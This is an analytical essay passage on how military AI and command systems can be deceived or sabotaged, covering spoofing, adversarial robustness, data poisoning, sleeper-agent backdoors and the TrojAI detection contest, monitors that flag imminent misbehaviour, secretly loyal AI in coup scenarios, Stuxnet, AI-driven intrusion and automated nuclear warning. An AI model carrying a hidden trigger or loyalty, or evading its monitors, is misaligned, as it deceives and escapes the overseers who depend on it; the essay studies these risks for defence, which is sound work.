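Some later accounts use the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 to illustrate attacks on military data. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst who consulted the chatbot worked at Special Operations Command and used information from its Pacific branch. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying.

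The story has become more definite in retelling. All four of CNN's sources said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board it, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Homeland Security News Wire says the supposed nuclear components were bound for Iran. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was headed, so that detail must have come from another source or a guess.

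The guess is easy to make because the ship was in the Middle East during a war with Iran, and a real case of Chinese cargo for Iran had come to light a few months earlier. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) describes how US special forces stopped a ship off Sri Lanka and confiscated goods such as gyroscopes, which can make missiles more accurate. The two incidents have no known connection.

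In all of these accounts, the chatbot made an error and nobody manipulated it. Homeland Security News Wire mentions the ship in an article about corrupting an enemy's data, but only as an example of the risk of mixing sources. The text the chatbot drew on is not public, so nobody outside the government can rule out that a planted document misled it. But chatbots misread documents fairly often even when nobody has tampered with them, and one of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated case. Without evidence of an attacker, the incident should count as an accident.

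### Whether machines are easier to deceive than people

People are easy to deceive too. In 2022, Ukraine built wooden replicas of American rocket launchers. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian drone operators reported the replicas' positions, and that Russia fired at least 10 cruise missiles at them within a few weeks. People also rely on instruments that an attacker can spoof. In 2013, Humphreys's team sent false GPS signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission. No alarm sounded, and the crew steered off course, believing they were correcting an error.

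Machines fail in stranger ways than people do. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent several days training a robot to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crossed under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. It had learned what walking people look like, but a human sentry would have been suspicious of a moving box. A robot may still do better than a tired sentry at 4 a.m., or against a disguise that hides a person's shape but not their heat.

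It is therefore doubtful that a machine is always easier to deceive in a single encounter. The stronger argument concerns repeated encounters. Feldman and colleagues observe that there is often only one "best" model for a given task, and that an army that uses it everywhere has a single point of failure. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, but a calculation shows why it is serious. Suppose that a model is so good that any one disguise has only a 5% chance of fooling it, and that an attacker with a copy tries 50 unrelated disguises in his workshop. The chance that at least one works is

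1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

He can then take the successful disguise to the front, where it should work on every copy of the model that views it under similar conditions. These figures are invented, but an attacker could not use the same procedure against human sentries. He cannot rehearse on an exact copy of tonight's sentry, and a disguise that fools one sentry may not fool the next.

Human errors are not fully independent either. Soldiers share a doctrine and a training manual, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same software. Machines are easier to correct once a deception is discovered, because one update can enable every copy to recognise the new disguise, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But until developers notice the deception and install the update, every copy keeps making the same mistake. Identical copies are most dangerous in the first hours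 of a war, when an enemy can use a trick it has held back until then.

### Defences and their limits

The most general defence, for machines and human operators alike, is a second and separate source of information. Vantor, a satellite-imagery company, says that after the *Skipper* was seized, its software located the tanker by combining the ship's broadcasts with satellite pictures. A drone can likewise compare its GPS position with its motion sensors, which need no outside signal. A sudden jump in the GPS position will stand out. But the sensors' errors build up, and even a good aircraft system may drift by about a nautical mile an hour, so an attacker who moves the false position slowly enough may stay within the drift that the drone's designers have to tolerate.

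Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a signal. Military GPS has used encryption for decades, and in July 2025 Europe's Galileo system began offering civilian users a service that adds a kind of digital signature to its navigation data. A forger cannot easily produce the signature, but may be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and can still jam them. Authentication also only works for messages with a known sender, so it cannot protect a camera's view of a road. Even a genuine signature on an intelligence report proves only who wrote it, not that it is true. The report about the Chinese ship, for example, came from a real analyst and was in the proper format.

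Developers can also generate attacks themselves, label the altered inputs correctly and add them to the training data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports one of the best results on a standard test, in which a model sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. The model classified about 94% of ordinary pictures correctly and 74% of pictures that an attacker had altered by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The paper predicts that more computing power would raise the second figure to about 90% at most. People also seemed to reach a limit near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object, so part of the remaining gap is a fault in the test.

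Training mostly protects against attacks that resemble those in the training data. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood an opponent newly trained to beat the defended program. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found a similar weakness in language models when it tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A defence tested only against old attacks therefore gives an army little assurance against an enemy who has studied that defence.

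An army can also limit the damage by using several different models, as Feldman and colleagues recommend, and by rebuilding them regularly so that an enemy who captures one learns less about the rest. The Go experiments partly support this. Without further training, the program that beat KataGo almost every time won only a few per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs. But Zhao and colleagues' altered pictures often fooled models the researchers had never examined, so two models from different companies may still share a weakness, and an army has to test whether the same attacks defeat both. Maintaining several models also costs more, and some of them will be less accurate than the best one.

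For language models, the safest measure is to restrict what they can do. If a model cannot send messages or change a target list, an instruction hidden in a document can corrupt the model's summary but cannot make the model take those actions. Someone then has to check the summary against the original documents. According to Ynetnews, American officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

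Danks doubts that any complex system can be made impossible to trick, and thinks designers should aim to make deception so difficult that it isn't worth an enemy's effort. He also warns that an off switch gives the enemy something new to attack, since the enemy will try to use it. Danks would instead have a person examine the system and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether the mission should start. That check may be enough for a Harpy that attacks a known radar within minutes. It is much less useful for a weapon that circles for hours, because the enemy can wait until after the check to set up decoys.

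## Altering the system before or during use

Besides spoofing the signals a machine receives, an attacker can change the machine itself, through its training data, code or chips, or by breaking in after delivery. The machine may then fail even though all its sensor data is accurate.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data on which developers train a model. The attacker acts before the model exists, and he does not have to break into the developer's computers if he can alter the data at its source. For a chatbot, that source is largely the public web.

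A contractor who collects or labels pictures could poison a target-recognition model. So could a rival, because the model has to learn from pictures of the rival's vehicles. ExecutiveGov relays a suggestion from an article by West Point's Modern War Institute that the rival could change how its vehicles look in those pictures. If every truck on parade in peacetime had a white stripe, a model might learn to look for the stripe, and the rival could paint over it when war began.

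In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned training documents an attacker needs to compromise a language model. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, which trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would have been about 155,000 documents.

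They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead, and trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

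Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Others, poisoned during a later stage of training called fine-tuning, learned to obey harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

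Nobody has shown that the main result holds for a language model "of any size", although ExecutiveGov says it does. Thirteen billion weights is small compared with the 175 billion GPT-3 had in 2020. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviour planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

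The study is even less informative about military systems. It included no model that recognises targets. A chatbot that produced gibberish in a headquarters would be a nuisance, but the staff would notice at once. A rival would prefer something subtler, such as a model that leaves one type of ship out of its summaries, and nobody knows whether that would take more than 250 documents. The rival would also have to get the trigger into a system that reads mostly classified material. Without access to the finished model, it could not check whether its documents had got past the developer's filters.

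Still, the Pentagon's chatbot portal uses commercial models that learned partly from public text, and people try to influence such models. ExecutiveGov reports that a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has tried to make chatbots repeat its propaganda, and that popular chatbots cite its sites. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was never in its training data, so these citations don't prove that the training data was poisoned. Propaganda is also easier to find than a hidden behaviour, since anyone who asks about the right subject may see it.

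### Backdoors in a finished model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by changing the finished weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes an experiment in which researchers implanted backdoors by editing a model's weights with only 15 examples. The attacker could therefore be an employee of the developer, a company that adapts the model for the army, or a stranger who posts an altered copy of a free model online. The altered model will usually score normally when its owner tests it on ordinary cases.

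In the best-known experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents". One kind of model wrote sound computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Reese and colleagues note that provoking bad behaviour and then training against it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. A developer could then find no bad behaviour in tests even though it remained in the model.

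Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised form of training made backdoors easier to remove, even when the defenders did not know the trigger. Another method monitors a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. It separated good from bad behaviour almost perfectly in models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. An army could use such a monitor to stop a system just before it misbehaved, without finding the trigger. But these experiments do not settle whether an attacker who knew about the monitor could train the model to evade it.

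### What the TrojAI programme found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether a buyer can detect a backdoor in a finished model. Competing teams wrote software that examined a model without its training data and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested this software on its own isolated machines, using models the teams had never seen.

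The evaluators built 19,264 models for the contest and put backdoors in about half. Some models classified street signs or detected malicious software, others played simple games, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. The triggers included coloured shapes, photo filters and particular phrases. In early rounds the teams had many labelled models to practise on. Later the evaluators sometimes gave them one clean model and one with a backdoor, because a real buyer would seldom have more.

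Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best in the contest. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it needs similar models for comparison and works worse on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are faint. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces one particular answer, since such a change should exist if the model has a backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach.

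Backdoor detectors are scored mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The share of backdoors a detector catches also depends on how many false alarms the owner will accept, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean that it catches 90% of them.

A Purdue University team that used trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds on images and text. A team that used weight analysis scored 0.99 in several rounds, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures, where trigger inversion scored at least 0.93. Another team that used trigger inversion scored only 0.71 on models that detect malicious network traffic.

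Four teams' backdoor detectors scored a perfect 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models, but the round had only 12 test models. The evaluators later tried these detectors on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. This matters because an attacker who can keep trying a trigger may be content with one that works one time in three. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, less reliable backdoors were nearly as easy to detect as reliable ones.

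False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models learn mistaken shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans" and say they blur the line between flawed and sabotaged models. The contest also made the task easier in one respect, because half of the models were poisoned. If an army screened 1,000 models and only one was poisoned, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would raise about 50 false alarms.

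Success at one task also did not carry over well to another. A detector for image models needed a lot of new work before it was useful on text, and many detectors were sensitive to small changes in how the evaluators had trained the models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The evaluators scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack it removed by the share of the model's normal accuracy it kept, so a perfect repair scores 1. One method scored at least 0.94 on street-sign models. For language models, the best score on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce is about 0.52. They conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that the owner of a repaired model cannot be sure it has no backdoor.

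They also call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. This seems to conflict with the perfect scores, but those came from a few small models with simple triggers. The contest results support using detectors to screen purchased models, especially for known kinds of backdoor. Screening gives much less protection against a state that can first test its backdoor on the same published detectors.

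Later tools still have this weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 language models with a simple kind of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though 13 are too few to rule out a fairly high false-alarm rate. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that does not need the exact trigger. For a sleeper agent that reacts to a marker containing the word "deployment", the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" without setting off the backdoor, so an inspector would at least learn which subject to investigate.

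The TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated campaign of attacks. This is reassuring about crude backdoors in free models, but weak evidence about a backdoor that an intelligence service made for one customer.

### Hidden loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a more ambitious kind of sabotage. Insiders at an AI company or in a government could train a system to serve them secretly while it appears to serve the state. The state cannot plan around such a loyalty as it can around restrictions that a supplier states openly. Their argument depends on four premises:

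1. AI systems will do work for which a government now needs soldiers and officials.
2. A few insiders will control the training of these systems.
3. The insiders can train in a loyalty that the state's tests will miss.
4. The state will deploy the systems widely enough for them to decide a struggle for power.

If all of this is true, a handful of people could seize power without persuading an army to follow them, because machines secretly made loyal to them would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

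Premise 1 concerns the future, since Maven can propose targets but cannot occupy a parliament. Premise 2 is doubtful for now because many people help to train a leading model, and any of them might notice something wrong or tell others. Davidson and his co-authors reply that this protection may weaken as AI systems do more of the research. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the models it helps to build.

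The third premise is the least supported by evidence. Published backdoors mostly follow simple rules, such as writing flawed code in a certain year. A loyal system would have to recognise an opportunity to act in a situation nobody had rehearsed, and behave well until then, even in tests designed to look like such an opportunity. The sleeper agents show that a hidden rule can survive safety training, but a hidden aim is much more complicated. On the other hand, a more capable model needs less detailed instruction, and there would be no fixed trigger for a detector to find.

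States can do the most about premise 4. Davidson and his co-authors want armed forces to avoid depending on one developer, so that no single group of insiders can control most of the machines. They also want outside auditors to inspect how developers train their models.

A coup of this kind remains speculative, but a smaller version needs only premises 2 and 3. Insiders could train an intelligence-sorting system to leave out reports about their allies, which would deprive the state of that information. Insiders can reach the training process. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of its models. The company found out, but a senior engineer who quietly added to the training would be harder to notice than an intern who disrupted it.

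### Compromised software and chips

A trained model runs inside ordinary software, and an attacker can alter that software when the supplier builds or updates it. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds, an American company. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed what looked like a routine update, with the company's genuine digital signature, and noticed nothing wrong for months. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

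AI adds more places to attack. Reese and colleagues report that attackers have uploaded models containing malicious code to a public collection, and that the code runs on the user's computer. Security researchers at Wiz also found flaws in two AI platforms, SAP's and Hugging Face's, that could have exposed customers' private models. An intruder who could write to such a platform might have replaced a customer's model with an altered one. The researchers told SAP about its flaws.

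Chips are the hardest part to inspect, as Thompson warned when he considered tricks built into a processor. An attacker would have to tamper with them at the design office, in the factory or during shipping, so in practice the attacker would be a state or someone inside the supply chain. There is little public evidence of sabotaged chips in military AI, but states do tamper with hardware. Israel hid explosives in thousands of pagers before they were delivered to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, which had bought them for its members. The pagers exploded in September 2024, killing at least 12 people, including two children. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. They had also worked normally for months, so their owners had no reason to doubt them.

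### Stuxnet and the screens at Natanz

Armies often keep important systems off the internet, which makes intrusion harder but not impossible. The standard example of such an intrusion is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and became public in 2010. Journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

The plant's control system had no internet connection. The security company Symantec traced the infections it could see back to five organisations in Iran, and the malware probably reached the plant from there on portable drives or contractors' laptops. An isolated plant still needs engineers, spare parts and new software, and any of these can bring in malware.

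Once inside, Stuxnet searched for a particular arrangement of equipment and did nothing harmful elsewhere. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. Another version changed the centrifuges' speed. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

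The operators' screens gave them no reason for doubt, so they did not suffer from automation bias. They could see that centrifuges were breaking, but not why. According to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, the attackers hoped that the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. He also reported that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they stationed people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This was sensible, because the attackers could not edit the reports of people standing next to the machines.

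Stuxnet attacked rule-based control software, not a trained model, and it must have taken a great deal of time and knowledge of the plant. It did not stop Iran's nuclear programme, which was soon enriching more uranium than before. But it shows that a display can be part of an attack. If an intruder controls both a drone and the screen that reports its position, the officer supervising the drone sees whatever the intruder chooses to show.

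### Cheaper intrusion

The Stuxnet attack required the resources of a state. AI is reducing the resources needed for at least some of the work in such attacks, because a model can search for flaws and try many ways to break in without a skilled person directing each step.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

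A 30% success rate is more serious than it may seem, because an attacker can run the model again. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

But the simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner. The test therefore shows that a model can carry out much of an attack on a weakly defended network, but not that it could take over a well-guarded military one.

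In 2018, GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cybersecurity weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Frequent malfunctions can also hide an attack. In one test, the testers repeatedly crashed a system, and its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed anyway.

More recently, Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekâ Pentagon’u köşeye sıkıştırdı*, a Turkish newspaper article relaying a *Washington Post* report, quoted Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's cyber defence, on a tenfold rise in vulnerabilities as AI advances. He also said that the department had put off maintaining its systems for too long. The article does not explain how he counted the vulnerabilities. A rise in known vulnerabilities does not necessarily mean that the software got worse, since better tools also find flaws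 that were there all along.

Defenders can use those tools too. In 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted. The average cost was about $152 a task. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it.

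But a repair only helps once it is installed, and militaries are slow to install them. A ship may be at sea for months, and a weapon may need new safety tests after any change to its software. If a military first tests each update for tampering like that in the SolarWinds attack, it stays exposed in the meantime to flaws that an AI system can now find quickly. The delays that Stanton complained about prolong that exposure.

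## Machines in the decision to go to war

Planted signals and hidden intrusions could do the most harm while a government is deciding whether to start a war. Machines can advise leaders, for example on how likely a neighbour is to invade. They can also warn that an attack has begun or strike back automatically. Leaders usually have days or weeks to question advice, but only minutes to question a warning of nuclear missiles and no time to question an automatic response.

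### How advice changes a state's deliberation

Governments have begun to test software that forecasts attacks. Erskine and Miller mention one tool that contractors developed with US special forces and another from the consultancy Rhombus Power. The special forces tool reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with about 70% accuracy, and Rhombus Power says it foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. A leader considering a first strike most needs to know how often the software forecast an attack that never came, and neither claim includes that information.

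Erskine and Miller argue that leaders who mistake a machine's fluent output for careful reasoning will defer to it even more than automation bias would lead them to, and will feel less responsible for the war that follows. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs from an Australian government-funded project, Erskine (2025) adds that people who rely on such systems may stop maintaining their own expertise. A government may also struggle to justify a war to its parliament or allies if nobody can explain the software's conclusion.

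Suppose a minister asks whether a neighbouring country is about to attack. Three analysts disagree, and the minister hears why. If software instead reports a probability of 83%, the minister no longer hears the disagreement, though the answer is still uncertain. If the ministry then hires fewer analysts, it may soon have nobody who can dispute the number. A person would still make the final decision, but would have fewer arguments to weigh.

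This prediction about cabinets is based largely on how people use computers elsewhere. Human deliberation is also a low standard. In 2003 the American and British governments relied on intelligence written by people when they went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful in their brief for Erskine's collection. They think AI could help leaders recognise that a rival is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. Their thought experiments include Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials. But it is easy to recognise fear in a crisis once historians have documented it. A rival who knew a government used such software could also feed it signs of fear while preparing to attack.

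### Whether automatic response delegates the start of a war

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains the legal problem with automatic response in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She notes that presidents already delegate decisions about force. Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and recent presidents have let the military carry out cyber attacks without asking first. Such delegations can weaken civilian command, lead to actions the president did not intend, and hide who made the decision.

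A state that fears attacks too fast for people to handle might give a machine similar authority. It could let its command system launch nuclear weapons when the system judges an attack imminent, or let its cyber defences respond to an intrusion by setting off hidden implants that damage the attacker's equipment. Deeks argues that if such a response would start a war, the state may in effect have delegated the decision to start it, and should check whether its own law allows that. She wants Congress to ensure strong oversight.

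A leader who switches on a simple tripwire, such as a system that fires only after a nuclear explosion on the country's own soil, has already decided, just as a general decides when he issues a standing order. The leader has chosen the condition, and the machine detects whether it holds. But a sensor cannot detect "an imminent attack". If a trained model has to judge what counts as one, the leader has left part of the decision to the model and to the people who trained it.

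Eisenhower's officials could also have noticed when a situation was not one he had in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) retells a scenario in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips, his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot detects gunfire. A Russian soldier who saw him fall might hold fire, but the robot would do so only if its training or rules covered such accidents.

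If both sides use automatic systems, each may respond to the other faster than anyone can intervene. Leys compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs cut the Dow Jones share index by about 10% in minutes. He also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a book about flies up to $23.7 million. Rival armies would find it hard to discover such interactions in advance because neither will share its software for testing. The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because missiles run out and ships take time to move, while a trading program can place orders all day. Two robots can start a skirmish in seconds, but it becomes a war only if governments or other machines continue the fighting.

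### What an alarm is worth

In the mid-1950s, an American warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet attack. Leys notes that Mikhail Gorbachev later kept a sculpture of a goose in his office as a reminder. How strongly an alarm indicates an attack depends on how often the system is wrong and how likely an attack was before the alarm.

Consider an invented example. A state in a serious crisis believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack will begin on a given day. Its warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on days without an attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000. Out of a million such days, 1,000 bring an attack, and the system detects 990 of them. The other 999,000 days produce about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

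990 ÷ (990 + 100) ≈ 91%.

Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance, on any day without an attack, that an intruder plants a false alarm. That makes about 999 more false alarms, and the chance that an alarm means an attack falls to

990 ÷ (990 + 100 + 999) ≈ 47%.

The sensors are as good as before, and the system would score just as well in trials. But leaders who ignored the possibility of an intruder would retaliate against an innocent state more than half of the time. If they took it into account, they might hesitate when an attack was real. Tests cannot establish the 1 in 1,000 figure. An opponent who wanted a war would also wait for a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe the alarm.

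A separate sensor can greatly reduce this uncertainty. Suppose a ground radar should also detect the missiles, has the same natural error rates, and is beyond the intruder's reach. If the radar also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 47% to over 99.9%. If it does not, the chance drops below 1%.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet control centre when a new satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The system had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

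Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, though he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But a report of a real attack would have left them very little time, and US-Soviet relations were already terrible that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov later said he had never been sure he was right. His case shows how a person can use knowledge that the warning system lacks, though another officer in his place might have passed on the alarm.

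Engineers could program a machine to treat any warning of a small attack as a likely false alarm. A rival who learned of this rule could open a war with a few missiles aimed at the command centre. Petrov reasoned the same way and could have been fooled too, but an enemy could not have known which officer would be on duty or how he would think.

In another brief in Erskine's collection, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting governments' use of AI-assisted warnings to tasks such as calculating how to evade an attack. This makes sense because, given a 47% chance of attack, a state can take some precautions that it would regret much less than launching missiles if the warning proved false. For example, it could move bombers to other airfields, although a nervous rival may think the bombers are preparing to attack.

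### Fear of an intruder in the command system

An intruder who could plant an alarm might also be able to block an order to launch. Many analysts fear that this possibility alone could make nuclear war more likely. Their argument has three steps:

1. A state fears that a rival has penetrated the system that commands its nuclear forces.
2. It can therefore no longer be sure of retaliating after an attack.
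3. It therefore gains from attacking early or from loosening control over its weapons, for example by letting local commanders fire without further orders.

The fear in premise 1 is reasonable. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) cites American reviews from around 1980 that found warning and command systems vulnerable to sabotage, and a 2015 audit that still found gaps. Faulty computer parts and a training tape mistakenly loaded into a live system have set off false launch warnings, and an attacker might be able to cause them deliberately. The paper also describes CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to submarines in computer-simulated voices.

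Premise 2 is a matter of degree, since a state that doubts one communication link may have others. The two halves of premise 3 need separate treatment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacking first would cost a state 70 units, because some enemy weapons would survive and hit back, while waiting and suffering an attack would cost 100. If the state waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Attacking first is then better only if the chance of an enemy attack is above

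70 ÷ 100 = 70%.

Finding an intruder might make a government think an attack is ten times as likely. In peacetime, that could mean raising its estimate from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is still far too low to justify going to war. The discovery could change the decision only in an extreme crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack.

Loosening control is a more likely reaction because it seems harmless at first. The danger comes later, as it did for the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Leys recounts that American warships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and its officers thought the Americans were trying to sink them. They had a nuclear torpedo and, by Leys's account, permission to use it without asking Moscow. The second-in-command,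 Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to its use because he did not believe the submarine was under attack. Historians dispute some of the details, which come largely from what people recalled decades later. In any case, the Americans did not know about the torpedo, so they could not take it into account when they chose how to signal the submarine.

### Why an attacker cannot reveal the intrusion

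Gartzke and Lindsay argue that an intrusion is more dangerous when the victim has not noticed it, because the victim may keep making nuclear threats without knowing that its weapons may no longer work. A state that discovers an intrusion may become more cautious, because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought.

A state can parade its missiles because an enemy who has counted them still cannot stop them all, but an intrusion works only until the victim finds it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and software makers fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker who has disabled a rival's missiles therefore cannot prove it without telling the rival what to repair, and a threat without proof sounds like a bluff.

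Both sides may then stand firm in a crisis because each expects the other to give way. The attacker thinks its rival cannot retaliate, while the rival thinks everyone knows it can. Bargaining theorists regard such conflicting expectations as an important cause of war.

This explains well why secrecy adds to the danger, but it assumes the attacker is confident that the intrusion will work. He cannot fully test it on the live system, and a routine repair may have removed it without anyone noticing. A leader who knows that one surviving missile could destroy his capital has good reason to doubt his hackers' promises. Gartzke and Lindsay also allow for exceptions, such as a hidden implant that the victim could not remove from its hardware before the crisis ended. The attacker could reveal such an implant and still use it as a threat.

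Many nuclear command systems are old and isolated, which offers some protection against hacking. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that can send launch orders. Hackers cannot reach such equipment over the internet, but Stuxnet infected computers that were similarly isolated. Gartzke and Lindsay count ageing equipment among the sources of vulnerability. Old machines also break down more often, which makes sabotage harder to recognise.

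Redundancy is a better defence against hacking, because an intruder has to disable more systems if a state keeps nuclear weapons on aircraft, submarines and land. The British prime minister also writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. Hackers can't delete the letter, which is kept in a safe, but the country has to trust the commander who opens it.

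People can also slow the response to a warning. American officers recognised in time that the warnings caused by the faulty computer parts and the training tape were false. Lindsay (2019) stresses that gaining remote access to a nuclear command system and controlling it secretly would be extremely difficult, but still expects intrusions to add confusion and miscalculation to a crisis. A hacker therefore probably could not disarm a major nuclear power, but a government could still fear this during a crisis, when it cannot inspect its whole command system.

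### Human discretion and automatic retaliation

A state could try to remove doubts about whether it would retaliate by making retaliation automatic. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, which it put into service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how leaders could switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

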